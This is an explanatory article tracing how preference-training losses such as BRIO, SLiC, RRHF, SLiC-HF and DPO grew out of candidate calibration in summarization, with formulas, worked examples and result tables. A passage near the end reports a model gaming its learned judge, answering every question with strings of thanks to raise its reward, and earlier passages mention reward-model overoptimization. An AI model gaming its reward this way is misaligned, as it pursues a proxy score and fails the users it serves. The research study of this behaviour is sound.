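# What direct preference losses inherited from candidate calibration methods, and what they changed

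## Why models were trained to rank their own outputs

Direct preference losses train a language model using two or more outputs for the same prompt and a judgement of which is better. They make the better output more probable relative to the worse one, without the reinforcement learning that earlier preference training relied on. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which a group at Stanford University published in May 2023. Closely related losses appeared slightly earlier in work on automatic summarization. In 2022 two groups had models write several summaries of the same document, scored the summaries automatically, and trained the models so that their probabilities followed the scores more closely. Competing outputs for the same input are called candidates, and this kind of training can be called candidate calibration.

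Candidate calibration methods and direct preference losses both began as ways to fix a flaw in the standard method of training a model to write. The flaw is easiest to see in how a model scores a whole text.

### The probability of an output

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, depending on the input x and on the tokens already written. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that make up an output y gives the probability of y as a whole. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum:

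log P(y | x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

This sum is the sequence log-likelihood of y. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the output. A 40-token summary whose tokens each had probability 0.5 has a log-likelihood of about −27.7. An extra token can only lower the total, so many systems use length normalization, which divides the total by the output's length before outputs are compared.

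Maximum-likelihood training is the usual way to set these probabilities. Each input in the dataset comes with an output that a person wrote, called the target text. Training raises the sequence log-likelihood of the target text, and the loss is the negative of that quantity, summed over the dataset. Most datasets have only one target text per input. If every input had a large number of them, this training might be enough. *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the SLiC method, points out that the relative frequencies of the targets would then indicate how probable each output should be.

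*BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) observes that a model trained on a single target summary would reach zero loss only by giving every other summary no probability. Real models do give other summaries some probability, but the loss has no term that distinguishes between them. Suppose the target text for a news story is "Councillors voted on Tuesday to build the bridge", and the model could also write "The council approved the bridge" or "The council rejected the bridge". The first alternative is fine and the second is false, but neither enters the loss on this example, so which one is more probable depends on what the model learned from other examples. Label smoothing, a common refinement, moves a small share of the probability from the correct token to the rest of the vocabulary, but it spreads that share evenly, so "approved" and "rejected" still get equal amounts.

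A second difficulty is exposure bias. During training, the model predicts each token from the preceding tokens of the target text, but in use it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. Zhao and colleagues argue that the model's likelihoods become noisier as this output drifts away from the training data.

### Searching for a good output

This matters because generation uses the probabilities to choose between outputs. Beam search, long the default in summarization and translation, keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial outputs, extends each by a token, and again keeps only the most probable. A variant, diverse beam search, splits the beams into groups and penalizes similarity between the groups. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Nucleus sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) proposed, draws only from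 the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen level.

Summarization researchers mostly use ROUGE to measure results. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced this family of metrics, which counts the words and word sequences that a machine's summary shares with summaries written by people. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words.

A wider beam examines more possibilities and usually ends with a more probable output, but that output is often worse. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) calls this the "beam search curse" and lists many papers that ran into it. Many of them attribute it to a bias towards short outputs, and others to the architecture or the training. Liu and colleagues reproduced it with BART, a widely used pretrained model for generating text from text. BART's summaries of news articles scored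 44.29 on ROUGE-1 with a beam width of 4 and 42.79 with a width of 100. The damage is more visible in open-ended writing, where searching for the most probable text tends to produce bland text or a phrase repeated in a loop.

Practitioners worked around this by tuning the beam width on held-out data, normalizing for length and blocking repeated phrases. Zhao and colleagues saw these workarounds as symptoms of one problem, which is that the model's likelihoods do not rank its own outputs correctly.

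### BRIO's test

Liu and colleagues tested how well BART ranked its own summaries before they proposed any new training. They had BART generate candidate summaries for articles from CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news stories whose published highlights serve as target texts. For each article, they kept the candidates with the best and worst ROUGE scores, then counted how often BART gave the better one the higher probability. It did so 54.80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

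The better candidates in these pairs averaged 53.99 on ROUGE-1 and the worse ones 33.48, so near ties cannot explain the result. In the same paper, the rank correlation between likelihood and ROUGE-1 across sixteen of BART's own candidates per article was also low, at 0.047, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation.

Every candidate came from BART's own search, so BART already gave all of them fairly high probability. The test therefore doesn't show that BART would rank a sensible summary below gibberish, and it very likely would not. But the test does measure the comparison that decoding needs, because a search has to choose among the candidates it has kept. ROUGE is also an imperfect measure of summary quality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) cites several papers that found it to correlate poorly with human judgements, and a human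 reader would presumably have agreed with BART on some of the pairs. It is hard to believe that this happened in anything like 45% of them when the ROUGE gap was twenty points.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

Liu and colleagues called a model "coordinated" if it gave better candidates higher probability. Half a year later, Zhao and colleagues called such a model "calibrated" and named their method sequence likelihood calibration. The term was a slightly unfortunate choice because it already had a settled meaning in machine learning.

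Calibration usually means agreement between confidence and accuracy. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of predictions in its bin.

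A model can rank its outputs correctly without being calibrated, and it can be calibrated without ranking them correctly. Suppose a model gives three candidates the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, in the true order of their quality. Squaring these numbers and rescaling them to add up to one gives roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The order stays the same, but the probability of the first candidate has changed, and at most one of the two values can match the model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues give an example of the opposite case, a generator that spreads its probability evenly over all tokens, which they count as perfectly calibrated even though it would write nonsense.

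Instruction tuning can improve how a model ranks answers while making its probabilities less reliable as percentages. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after instruction tuning on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Accuracy, which measures ranking here because it records whether the right option received the highest probability, rose by 3.7 percentage points on average. Expected calibration error rose by 13.1 points. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same overconfidence as a side effect of preference training, including DPO. Ranking and the reliability of probabilities can also improve together. BRIO trained BART to put candidates in the right order, and this also brought BART's token-level confidence closer to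 its accuracy. In the names of these methods, though, "calibration" refers only to the order of the candidates.

### Asking people instead

BRIO and SLiC both judged a candidate by its closeness to the target text, which becomes a clear limitation once a model writes well. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) note in *SLiC-HF* that ROUGE measures similarity to the human-written summary, so it cannot detect when another summary is better. Target texts scraped from the web are also often mediocre.

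A way around this already existed when BRIO appeared. In September 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had criticized maximum-likelihood training more broadly. They argued that it does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, and that it raises the probability of every human-written text in the data, including bad ones. To address this, they used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI and others later applied to chat assistants. RLHF has three stages.

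Supervised fine-tuning on target texts first produces the SFT model. People then compare outputs. For a Reddit post, a labeler saw two summaries and picked the better one. Each judgement is a preference pair, with a chosen and a rejected response. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 of these comparisons. The labels are noisy. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

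From the pairs the team trained a reward model, a copy of the SFT model with an added layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for how good output y is. Its loss on one pair is

−log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so their absolute level is arbitrary.

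In the third stage the model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifts the parameters so that high-scoring summaries become more probable. The score that PPO maximizes has a second part:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ P(y | x) / P_SFT(y | x) ]

Here P is the model being trained and P_SFT is a frozen copy of the SFT model, called the reference model. The subtracted term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the trained model gives an output ten times the probability that the reference model does, the output's reward falls by about 2.3β. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model.

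Stiennon and colleagues had two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from collapsing onto a single way of answering. It also keeps the outputs similar to those on which the reward model was trained. A reward model's scores are unreliable for text unlike its training data, and without a penalty PPO could train the model to produce text that the reward model scores too highly.

People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Part of this advantage came from the summaries being longer, but people still preferred those of the 6.7-billion-parameter model about 65% of the time after a correction for length.

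PPO is also complicated to run. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, count four models that it has to hold in memory: the model being trained, the reward model, the reference model, and a value model that estimates how much reward to expect. The model being trained also has to generate new text throughout training, which is slow, and there are many settings to tune.

Candidate calibration losses already trained a model on its likelihoods for better and worse outputs, without reinforcement learning. They lacked only human judgments of which outputs were better. Yuan and colleagues adapted BRIO's ranking loss, which they credited, and used human preferences to set the order. *SLiC-HF* did the same with SLiC. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) instead started from the RLHF objective, including its KL penalty, and rewrote it as a classification loss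 on preference pairs.

Histories of the field tend to start with that last paper, which came fourteen months after the first. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes "direct alignment algorithms" as the methods that followed from DPO, which take gradient steps on preference data without an intermediate reward model. RRHF, which came out a month before DPO and used a reward model to order its responses, hardly fits that description. It is still a direct preference loss in the wider sense, because it trains the language model on better and worse outputs without reinforcement learning.

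| First posted | Method | Paper | Tasks | What decided the order of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | BRIO | Liu and colleagues | News summarization | ROUGE against the target text |
| September 2022 | SLiC | Zhao and colleagues | Summarization, question answering, question generation, data-to-text | Similarity to the target text in the model's internal representations |
| April 2023 | RRHF | Yuan and colleagues | Dialogue | A reward model trained on human preferences |
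| May 2023 | SLiC-HF | Zhao and colleagues | Summarization of Reddit posts | Human preference labels, or a model trained on them |
| May 2023 | DPO | Rafailov and colleagues | Sentiment control, summarization, dialogue | Preference labels on pairs of outputs |

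## The ranking losses of BRIO, SLiC, RRHF and SLiC-HF

Once a metric or a person has ranked the candidates, training must turn that ranking into a loss that gradient descent can minimize. BRIO, RRHF and SLiC-HF use a hinge loss, and three of the four losses that SLiC compares are also hinge losses. The papers use different symbols (the margin is λ in BRIO and β in SLiC), so the formulas below share one notation, where ℓ(y) is the sequence log-likelihood log P(y | x) of a candidate y, |y| is its length in tokens, and δ is the margin.

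### The pairwise hinge

The simplest version takes two candidates for the same input:

max(0, δ − ℓ(better) + ℓ(worse))

SLiC's "rank loss", which SLiC-HF also uses, is zero when the log-likelihood of the better candidate exceeds that of the worse one by at least δ. Otherwise, it equals the amount by which the difference falls short of δ.

Because ℓ is a logarithm, a lead of δ means that the better candidate is e^δ times as probable as the worse one. The required ratio is about 2.7 in SLiC-HF, where δ = 1, and about 22,000 in SLiC's final experiments, where δ = 10. Small differences between tokens can add up to a lead that large over a sequence. For example, two 40-token summaries differ by 10 if the log-probabilities of their tokens differ by 0.25 on average.

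While the lead is shorter than δ, the derivative of the hinge loss is −1 with respect to ℓ(better) and +1 with respect to ℓ(worse), whether the lead is 0.1 short or 50 short. A training step therefore raises ℓ(better) and lowers ℓ(worse) with equal weight. Once the lead reaches δ, both derivatives are zero and the pair stops affecting the model. With the logistic loss, which reward models use and DPO later adopted, the gradient instead shrinks gradually as the lead grows.

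The ranking losses give a badly misordered pair no more weight than a slightly misordered one, which probably helps when some of the labels are wrong. They also stop widening the gap between two candidates once it is large enough. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-likelihoods, so a model can reach the margin by making both candidates less probable, as long as the worse one falls further. All four methods add a supervised term alongside the ranking loss.

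### BRIO's list-wise loss

Liu and colleagues applied the hinge to a whole list. They generated 16 candidates per article and sorted them by ROUGE, so that y₁ is the best and y₁₆ the worst. Each candidate gets a length-normalized score,

s(y) = ℓ(y) / |y|^α

where the exponent α sets how strongly length counts. The loss adds up a hinge for every pair:

Σ max(0, (j − i)δ − s(yᵢ) + s(yⱼ)), over all pairs with i < j

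Sixteen candidates make 120 pairs. The margin by which the better candidate in a pair must lead grows with the difference in rank, from δ for adjacent candidates to 15δ for the best and worst.

The growing margin gives zero loss at exactly the same scores as a fixed margin of δ for all pairs. If every candidate leads the next one by δ, the best of 16 leads the worst by 15δ, and every other pair also has the lead that the growing margin requires. The two margins differ during training, because pairs that are far apart in the ranking contribute to the gradient for longer with the growing margin.

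Each pair adds one unit of upward gradient to its better candidate's score and one unit of downward gradient to its worse candidate's, so a candidate's total is the number of pairs in which it is better minus the number in which it is worse. If all 16 candidates start with equal scores, the best gets 15 units upward, the second gets 13, and so on down to the worst, which gets 15 units downward. The candidates in the middle hardly move because their upward and downward units nearly cancel.

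Liu and colleagues took α from the length penalty that the original model used in beam search, and they searched for δ between 0.00001 and 1. They chose α = 2 and δ = 0.001 for CNN/DailyMail, and α = 0.6 and δ = 0.1 for XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The two margins are in different units because the scores are divided by length raised to the power α. For two 60-token summaries under the CNN/DailyMail settings, a margin of 0.001 equals a difference of 3.6 in log-likelihood. For two 25-token summaries under the XSum settings, a margin of 0.1 equals a difference of about 0.7. Margins from different papers, or from different settings in the same paper, can be compared only after undoing the normalization.

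### The alternatives in SLiC

Zhao and colleagues compared the pairwise rank loss with three other losses, two of which need a numerical quality score q(y). In SLiC, q(y) is the candidate's similarity to the target text.

The margin loss makes the required lead proportional to the gap in quality:

max(0, δ · [q(better) − q(worse)] − ℓ(better) + ℓ(worse))

The better of two nearly equal summaries then needs only a tiny lead, whereas the rank loss requires the full δ, the same lead a good summary needs over a terrible one.

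The list-wise rank loss is BRIO's loss, which Zhao and colleagues credit, with ℓ in place of the length-normalized score:

Σ max(0, (j − i)δ − ℓ(yᵢ) + ℓ(yⱼ)), over all pairs with i < j

The expected reward loss has no hinge at all:

−Σᵢ q(yᵢ) · P(yᵢ | x) / Σₖ P(yₖ | x)

The fraction is a candidate's share of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. The loss is therefore the negative of the candidates' average quality, weighted by these shares. Training lowers it by moving probability towards candidates with high q. The loss has no margin to tune, which Zhao and colleagues count as an advantage.

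The size of its gradient with respect to a candidate's ℓ is the candidate's share multiplied by the distance between the candidate's quality and the weighted average. An excellent candidate with a very small share therefore gets almost no gradient, although this is the case in which the model's ranking is most wrong. A hinge loss would give that candidate a full unit of gradient.

### The versions for human preferences

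Yuan and colleagues kept the all-pairs structure of BRIO's loss in RRHF and simplified the rest. They fixed α at 1, so that a response's score is its average log-probability per token, and they removed the margin:

Σ max(0, s(worse) − s(better)), over all pairs with different rewards

RRHF gives two reasons for dropping the margin: the results were good without it, and tuning it takes time. The paper reports no comparison between the loss with a margin and the loss without one. Without a margin, tied scores have zero loss, so a model could satisfy the ranking term by giving every response the same score. A positive margin rules this out. This may matter little in practice, because RRHF also trains the model directly on the best response, which tends to break ties.

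Yuan and colleagues also deliberately used only the order of the rewards. PPO uses the reward values themselves, which mean little without the value model's estimate of the typical reward for a prompt. RRHF compares several responses to the same prompt, so it needs no such estimate.

The RRHF paper tested whether the ranking term improved results. Starting from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model already tuned to follow instructions, RRHF reached an average reward of −1.03, where higher is better. Training only on the best response, without the ranking term, reached −1.14. Alpaca itself scored −1.18, so removing the ranking loss eliminated most of the improvement. The differences are small, but the drop of 0.11 is much larger than the variation among three runs of a closely related configuration, which scored between −1.01 and −1.05.

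SLiC-HF went back to the pairwise hinge, with the chosen response as the better candidate and the rejected response as the worse:

max(0, δ − ℓ(chosen) + ℓ(rejected))

Zhao and colleagues say in *SLiC-HF* that they chose the rank loss because it is simple and fits pairwise feedback naturally. The margin loss and the expected reward loss need numerical quality scores, which preference pairs lack. A list-wise loss differs from the pairwise one only when there are more than two candidates to rank.

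### One pair under different losses

Because of these choices, the losses can treat the same pair in opposite ways. For example, a better candidate A might have 20 tokens and a log-likelihood of −24, and a worse candidate B 10 tokens and a log-likelihood of −14. The whole sequence A is then about 22,000 times less probable than B, but A has the higher average log-likelihood per token, at −1.2 compared with −1.4. The table assumes that A and B are neighbours in BRIO's ranking.

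| Loss | Score of A | Score of B | Lead A needs | Loss on this pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF, δ = 1 | −24 | −14 | 1 | 11 |
| SLiC rank loss, δ = 10 | −24 | −14 | 10 | 20 |
| RRHF | −1.2 | −1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| BRIO with α = 1 and any δ below 0.2 | −1.2 | −1.4 | δ | 0 |
| BRIO with its CNN/DailyMail settings | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.001 | 0 |
| BRIO with its XSum settings | −3.98 | −3.52 | 0.1 | 0.56 |

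SLiC-HF's loss is 1 + 24 − 14 = 11, so training raises A's log-probability and lowers B's until A leads by 1. RRHF's ranking loss is zero because its score already places A above B. The SLiC rank loss with δ = 10 is nearly twice SLiC-HF's, but its gradient is the same. The larger margin only keeps the pair active for longer, until A leads by 10.

Under BRIO, A scores higher than B only when α is above about 0.78. With the exponent of 0.6 used for XSum, B scores higher because it is shorter.

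Under the expected reward loss, A's share of the probability is about 0.000045, so the gradient is about 0.000045 times the difference in quality. This pair would barely change the model, even though the loss is high because nearly all the probability lies on the worse candidate.

The right treatment depends on how the model will later choose outputs. A search that compares total log-likelihoods would pick B over A, so the model would need correcting, whereas one that compares per-token averages would already pick A. This is a good argument for copying α from beam search, as Liu and colleagues do, because training then compares outputs the same way decoding does. The argument is weaker for a chat model that samples its answers, because sampling never compares two finished outputs.

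### Does it matter which loss one uses?

Only the SLiC paper directly compares several of these losses under one setup. Zhao and colleagues used a 500-million-parameter version of PEGASUS, a model pretrained for summarization, and four datasets: CNN/DailyMail, XSum, RedditTIFU-long and SAMSum. RedditTIFU-long contains informal Reddit stories with summaries by the people who posted them, and SAMSum contains chat dialogues with summaries by linguists.

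After fine-tuning on the target texts, the model generated 15 candidates for each training input by beam search. Training then continued with one of the four ranking losses plus a cross-entropy term. Zhao and colleagues tuned the learning rate and any margin separately for each loss, which makes the comparison fairer because a margin that suits one formula could work badly in another. They scored the results on validation data by the geometric mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L (which measures the longest matching sequence of words), averaged over the datasets. The gains are relative to the fine-tuned model before ranking.

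| Loss | What it uses from the quality scores | Average gain | ROUGE-1 on RedditTIFU | ROUGE-1 on SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model only | Nothing | – | 26.84 | 53.67 |
| Rank | The order of two candidates | +4.27% | 30.34 | 55.19 |
| Margin | The size of the gap between two | +3.63% | 30.84 | 54.58 |
| List-wise rank | The order of the whole list | +3.49% | 30.87 | 54.56 |
| Expected reward | The scores themselves | +3.47% | 30.99 | 54.42 |

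Because the rank loss performed best, Zhao and colleagues concluded that the relative order of candidates matters more than their absolute similarity to the target. Comparing rank with margin gives the cleanest evidence for this, since the two losses differ only in whether the required lead depends on the size of the quality gap. The rank loss also had the highest ROUGE-1 on three of the four datasets.

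But the list-wise loss also uses only the order of the candidates, and it did worse than the margin loss and about as well as expected reward. If discarding the absolute scores were what helped, the list-wise loss should have done well too. Some other feature, such as its growing margin, could have held it back, but other features could also explain the results of the two losses that use absolute scores.

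The gaps between the four losses are also small. The fine-tuned model's combined score works out to about 32.2, so the best and worst losses differ by a quarter of a point. Nearly two thirds of the rank loss's net lead over expected reward comes from SAMSum, which has only 818 validation examples. On RedditTIFU, the order of the four losses by ROUGE-1 is exactly reversed.

The four losses differ by roughly as much as the gain from one loss varies across the paper's comparisons. In several other comparisons, the expected reward loss was used with the same kind of candidates, similarity measure and cross-entropy term, and its gain was 3.20%, 3.70% or 3.96%. That is a range of 0.76 percentage points, compared with 0.80 between the four losses. The range is not pure chance variation, because Zhao and colleagues held shared settings constant within each comparison but changed them between comparisons.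 The paper gives a single figure per loss and no error bars. The hinge losses also had a second setting to tune, which may have helped them slightly.

It is safer to conclude only that all four losses clearly improved the model, and that training on order alone did little or no harm to the results. This is weaker than the published claim, but it is the part that mattered for learning from people, because their comparisons usually don't show how much better the preferred output is. Zhao and colleagues recommended the rank loss and used it for their final models, which had 2 billion parameters and covered eight tasks.

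### Where the losses came from

Yuan and colleagues name BRIO as the inspiration for RRHF's loss. SLiC-HF uses SLiC's loss unchanged, and five of its six authors had also worked on SLiC. SLiC-HF describes BRIO as similar in intent but does not cite RRHF, so the two groups apparently turned to human preferences independently.

Liu and colleagues cite *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2017) as a source for BRIO. That paper compared older sequence-level losses on a neural model, for translation and sentence summarization. Structured prediction means predicting an object with many connected parts, such as a sentence. Edunov and colleagues got their best results by combining a sequence-level loss with the usual token-level one, and BRIO also does this. SLiC's expected reward loss comes from the same paper.

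Liu and colleagues objected to many of the earlier margin losses, including some in that comparison. These losses compare one output, either the target text or its best available substitute, with the others, and reach zero once that output is far enough ahead. They don't constrain the order of the remaining candidates, so they leave out most of the comparisons that a search relies on. BRIO's sum over all pairs was meant to supply those comparisons.

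Ranking all the candidates was an older idea in machine translation, and Liu and colleagues cite it as a model for their loss. Hopkins and May (2011), in *Tuning as Ranking*, worked with statistical translation systems, which scored each candidate translation as a weighted sum of features. The standard method for setting the weights, MERT, adjusted them until the top candidate for each sentence did well on BLEU, a metric of overlap with human translations. The result did not depend on the order of the other candidates, and the method stopped working well with more than a few dozen features.

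Hopkins and May turned the problem into classification. If the score of a translation is w · x, where x lists its features and w the weights, then a better translation a outscores a worse translation b exactly when

w · (xₐ − x_b) > 0

So they took pairs of translations of the same sentence, subtracted one feature list from the other, and trained a linear classifier to tell which translation was better. With a support vector machine, the loss would be a hinge on the difference in scores, and with logistic regression it would be the same function of that difference as in a reward model's loss. Replacing the weighted sum of features with a neural model's log-likelihood gives, in outline, the pairwise losses of 2022 and 2023. Their method matched the established ones on three language pairs and handled thousands of features, up to 6,333 in one system.

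"Tuning as Ranking" (Hopkins and May, 2011) selected pairs more carefully than BRIO or SLiC. For each sentence, it drew 5,000 random pairs of candidate translations, discarded those whose scores on a sentence-level version of BLEU differed by less than 0.05, and kept the 50 with the largest differences. Hopkins and May explained that they wanted to rank good translations above bad ones, and that small differences were not worth learning. BRIO uses all 120 pairs of its candidates, and SLiC samples pairs uniformly. SLiC's rank loss therefore requires a full margin of δ even between two summaries of nearly equal quality, ordered by a difference in the metric that may be meaningless.

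## Who decides which output is better: metrics, learned judges and people

A ranking loss needs an ordering of outputs, and it works the same way whatever produced that ordering. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao and colleagues describe the judge as an arbitrary function that takes an input and two outputs and returns the better output. Between 2022 and 2023, this function changed much more than the losses did, as researchers replaced similarity to the target text with people's choices and models trained to predict them.

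### Similarity to the target text

BRIO usually ranked candidates by ROUGE, but Liu and colleagues also trained a version on candidates ranked by BERTScore. BERTScore uses BERT, a pretrained language model, to turn each token into a vector, then matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other. A candidate with "passed" where the target text has "approved" can therefore receive partial credit.

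SLiC uses the same idea but takes the vectors from the summarization model itself. As the model processes a summary, the last layer of its decoder computes a vector for each token, which depends on the surrounding words and on the source document. For spans of n tokens, the precision Pₙ is the average similarity between each span of the candidate and its best match in the target text. The recall Rₙ is the same average taken from the target text's side. The quality score combines them:

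q(y) = Σₙ 2PₙRₙ / (Pₙ + Rₙ), for n = 1, 2, 4 and 8

This needs no second model. It also keeps the training signal separate from ROUGE, with which the paper reports its results.

Zhao and colleagues compared this score with two alternatives on their four summarization datasets. Ordering candidates by ROUGE improved the combined ROUGE score by 3.26%, and ordering them by the decoder's vectors improved it by 3.20%. Ordering them by token embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model looks up before it processes any context, improved it by only 1.64%. Token embeddings did as well as the other two on CNN/DailyMail, but on XSum they left ROUGE-1 slightly lower than it was before ranking.

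### Did the models exploit the metrics?

Training on a metric can raise the score without improving the text. *SLiC-HF* describes earlier reinforcement learning systems that raised BLEU in translation or ROUGE in summarization while human ratings got worse. One way to check for this is to train on one metric and evaluate with another, as Liu and colleagues did on CNN/DailyMail.

| What ordered the candidates | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore |
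|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (BART before ranking) | 44.29 | 21.17 | 27.38 |
| ROUGE | 47.78 | 23.55 | 32.11 |
| BERTScore | 47.53 | 23.22 | 32.59 |

Each version does best on its own metric, but only by a small margin, and more than nine tenths of the gain carries over to the other metric. Liu and colleagues conclude that the improvement does not come from exploiting the weaknesses of one metric. SLiC's near tie between ROUGE and decoder vectors supports this conclusion.

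But all of these metrics compare a candidate with the same target text, so agreement between them cannot reveal a fault in that text. Ranking did keep one occasional fault in the target texts out of the summaries. In CNN/DailyMail, 331 of 11,490 target texts contain the phrase "click here", left over from web links. BART reproduced it in 96 summaries, while BRIO, which was trained to rank candidates, reproduced it in none, probably because candidates with the phrase rarely matched their target texts well.

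A model can learn a fault that runs through the whole dataset. In *BRIDO*, Lee, Goka and Ko (2025) measured how faithful summaries were to their articles using QAFactEval, which turns a summary's content into questions and checks whether the article gives the same answers. On CNN/DailyMail, BART scored 80.6, BRIO 65.9 and the target texts themselves 48.6. The order was the same on XSum, with smaller gaps. News highlights often contain facts that the article lacks, such as the name of an opinion writer, and BRIO had learned to resemble the highlights.

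The size of the drop is open to question. When Lee and colleagues had a language model rate consistency instead, BRIO scored slightly higher than BART. BRIO also paraphrases more, and a question-answering metric may score paraphrase lower than copying. About 24% of the word pairs in BRIO's summaries do not occur in the article, compared with 9% for BART and 49% for the target texts. Still, the target texts' poor score is a reason not to treat closeness to them as a measure of quality.

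### The ceiling, and the way past it

Even a target text with no errors limits how well a metric can score outputs, because a candidate that improves on the target loses points for every difference. This hardly matters while a model writes much worse than its targets, because moving closer to them usually improves its writing. But OpenAI's RLHF models had already written summaries of Reddit posts that people preferred to the target texts.

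Those models had learned from preference labels, so the labels were not new in 2023. SLiC-HF used the same roughly 64,000 comparisons to order pairs for a likelihood-ranking loss.

Zhao and colleagues first trained two kinds of judge on the comparisons, both using the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a pretrained model that maps text to text. The reward model takes a post with one summary and scores the summary by the probability it assigns to the word "Good". The ranker takes a post with two summaries and outputs "A" or "B". On held-out human comparisons, the ranker picked the preferred summary 73.23% of the time and the reward model 71.34%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that converting pairwise judgements into absolute scores loses some information.

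A 770-million-parameter T5 model, already fine-tuned on the target texts, then generated eight summaries of each post. The ranker compared them in a knockout tournament, and each of the seven matches supplied a better and a worse summary for the hinge loss. The ranker also evaluated each model on validation data by comparing its summaries with the target texts.

| Training after the SFT stage | ROUGE-1 | Average words | Win rate against target texts |
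|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.10 | 23.57 | 44.96% |
| Fine-tuning on the summaries people chose | 33.02 | 31.22 | 51.65% |
| Fine-tuning on the ranker's best of eight | 35.39 | 28.26 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF, pairs ordered by the reward model | 33.87 | 38.44 | 82.42% |
| SLiC-HF, pairs ordered by the ranker | 34.49 | 37.96 | 86.21% |

The win rate nearly doubled while ROUGE-1 fell by 0.6 points. Anyone choosing between these models by ROUGE would have picked the third row instead of the best one. Comparing the third row with the last also isolates the effect of the ranking loss, because both use the same eight candidates and the same ranker. The third row trains only on the winner and gets about half of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues also trained directly on the human pairs, without a judge, and reached 82.92%.

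These win rates come from the ranker that ordered the training pairs, so any quirk in its judgements would inflate them. The summaries also became 60% longer. Zhao and colleagues therefore showed human raters four summaries for each of 100 posts. The raters picked SLiC-HF's summary as the best 73% of the time, the target text 13%, and the SFT and best-of-eight models' summaries 5% each. The sample is small, but the lead is far too large for chance, and it confirms that the ranker's judgements reflected something people care about.

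The comparison with PPO is less decisive. Zhao and colleagues did not train their own PPO model, but used the summaries OpenAI had published from its 6-billion-parameter model. The two SFT models were about equal before preference training. Afterwards, raters favoured SLiC-HF in 66% of comparisons when it used the ranker and 56% when it used the reward model, though the second result was not statistically significant. SLiC-HF's summaries were somewhat longer, averaging 36.9 words against 33.0 in the ranker comparison, and the two methods performed similarly once the analysis controlled for length. SLiC-HF achieved this with a writing model an eighth the size of OpenAI's, but with a judge nearly twice as large as OpenAI's reward model. The result was still interesting because SLiC-HF needs no reinforcement learning.

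### What a comparison leaves out

Moving from metrics to people also reduced the information in each judgment. ROUGE scores each of BRIO's 16 candidates, which gives a complete order and the size of every gap. A person who compares two summaries provides at most one bit, and less when the labels are noisy. OpenAI's labelers agreed with its researchers 77% of the time, so each label carries only about 0.22 bits if the researchers' answers count as the truth and the errors are spread evenly. Specifying the order of 16 candidates takes about 44 bits.

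This comparison makes the metric look better than it is, because all 44 bits come from a formula and one target text, and the resulting order can be consistently wrong about quality. But a metric can rank any number of candidates without the expense of human annotators.

A trained judge offers much of this convenience. In SLiC-HF, a ranker trained on 64,000 human comparisons produced more than 800,000 ordered pairs of outputs, all written by the model being trained. RRHF used a public reward model for dialogue that agreed with held-out human labels only 68.49% of the time. Even so, in a human evaluation by Yuan and colleagues, RRHF's answers beat the responses that people had preferred in the original dataset 59 times, lost 11 times and tied 30 times.

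Learned judges can overrate worthless answers. This happened when Yuan and colleagues had the model generate new responses throughout training and scored them with a learned judge. The average reward rose from about −1.03 to 0.34, far above anything else in the paper, but perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to another language model, rose from about 15 to 64. The model had learned to answer every question with strings of thanks and offers of further help. A similarity metric would have given those answers a very low score because they share almost nothing with a target text. A learned judge doesn't compare answers with one, so it can correctly rate an answer above any in the data, but it can also make this kind of error.

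### Ties

In some pairs, neither output is better. A metric gives such outputs similar scores, but a forced choice between them doesn't record this. DPO's loss can't represent a tie either, because it treats one output in every pair as the winner.

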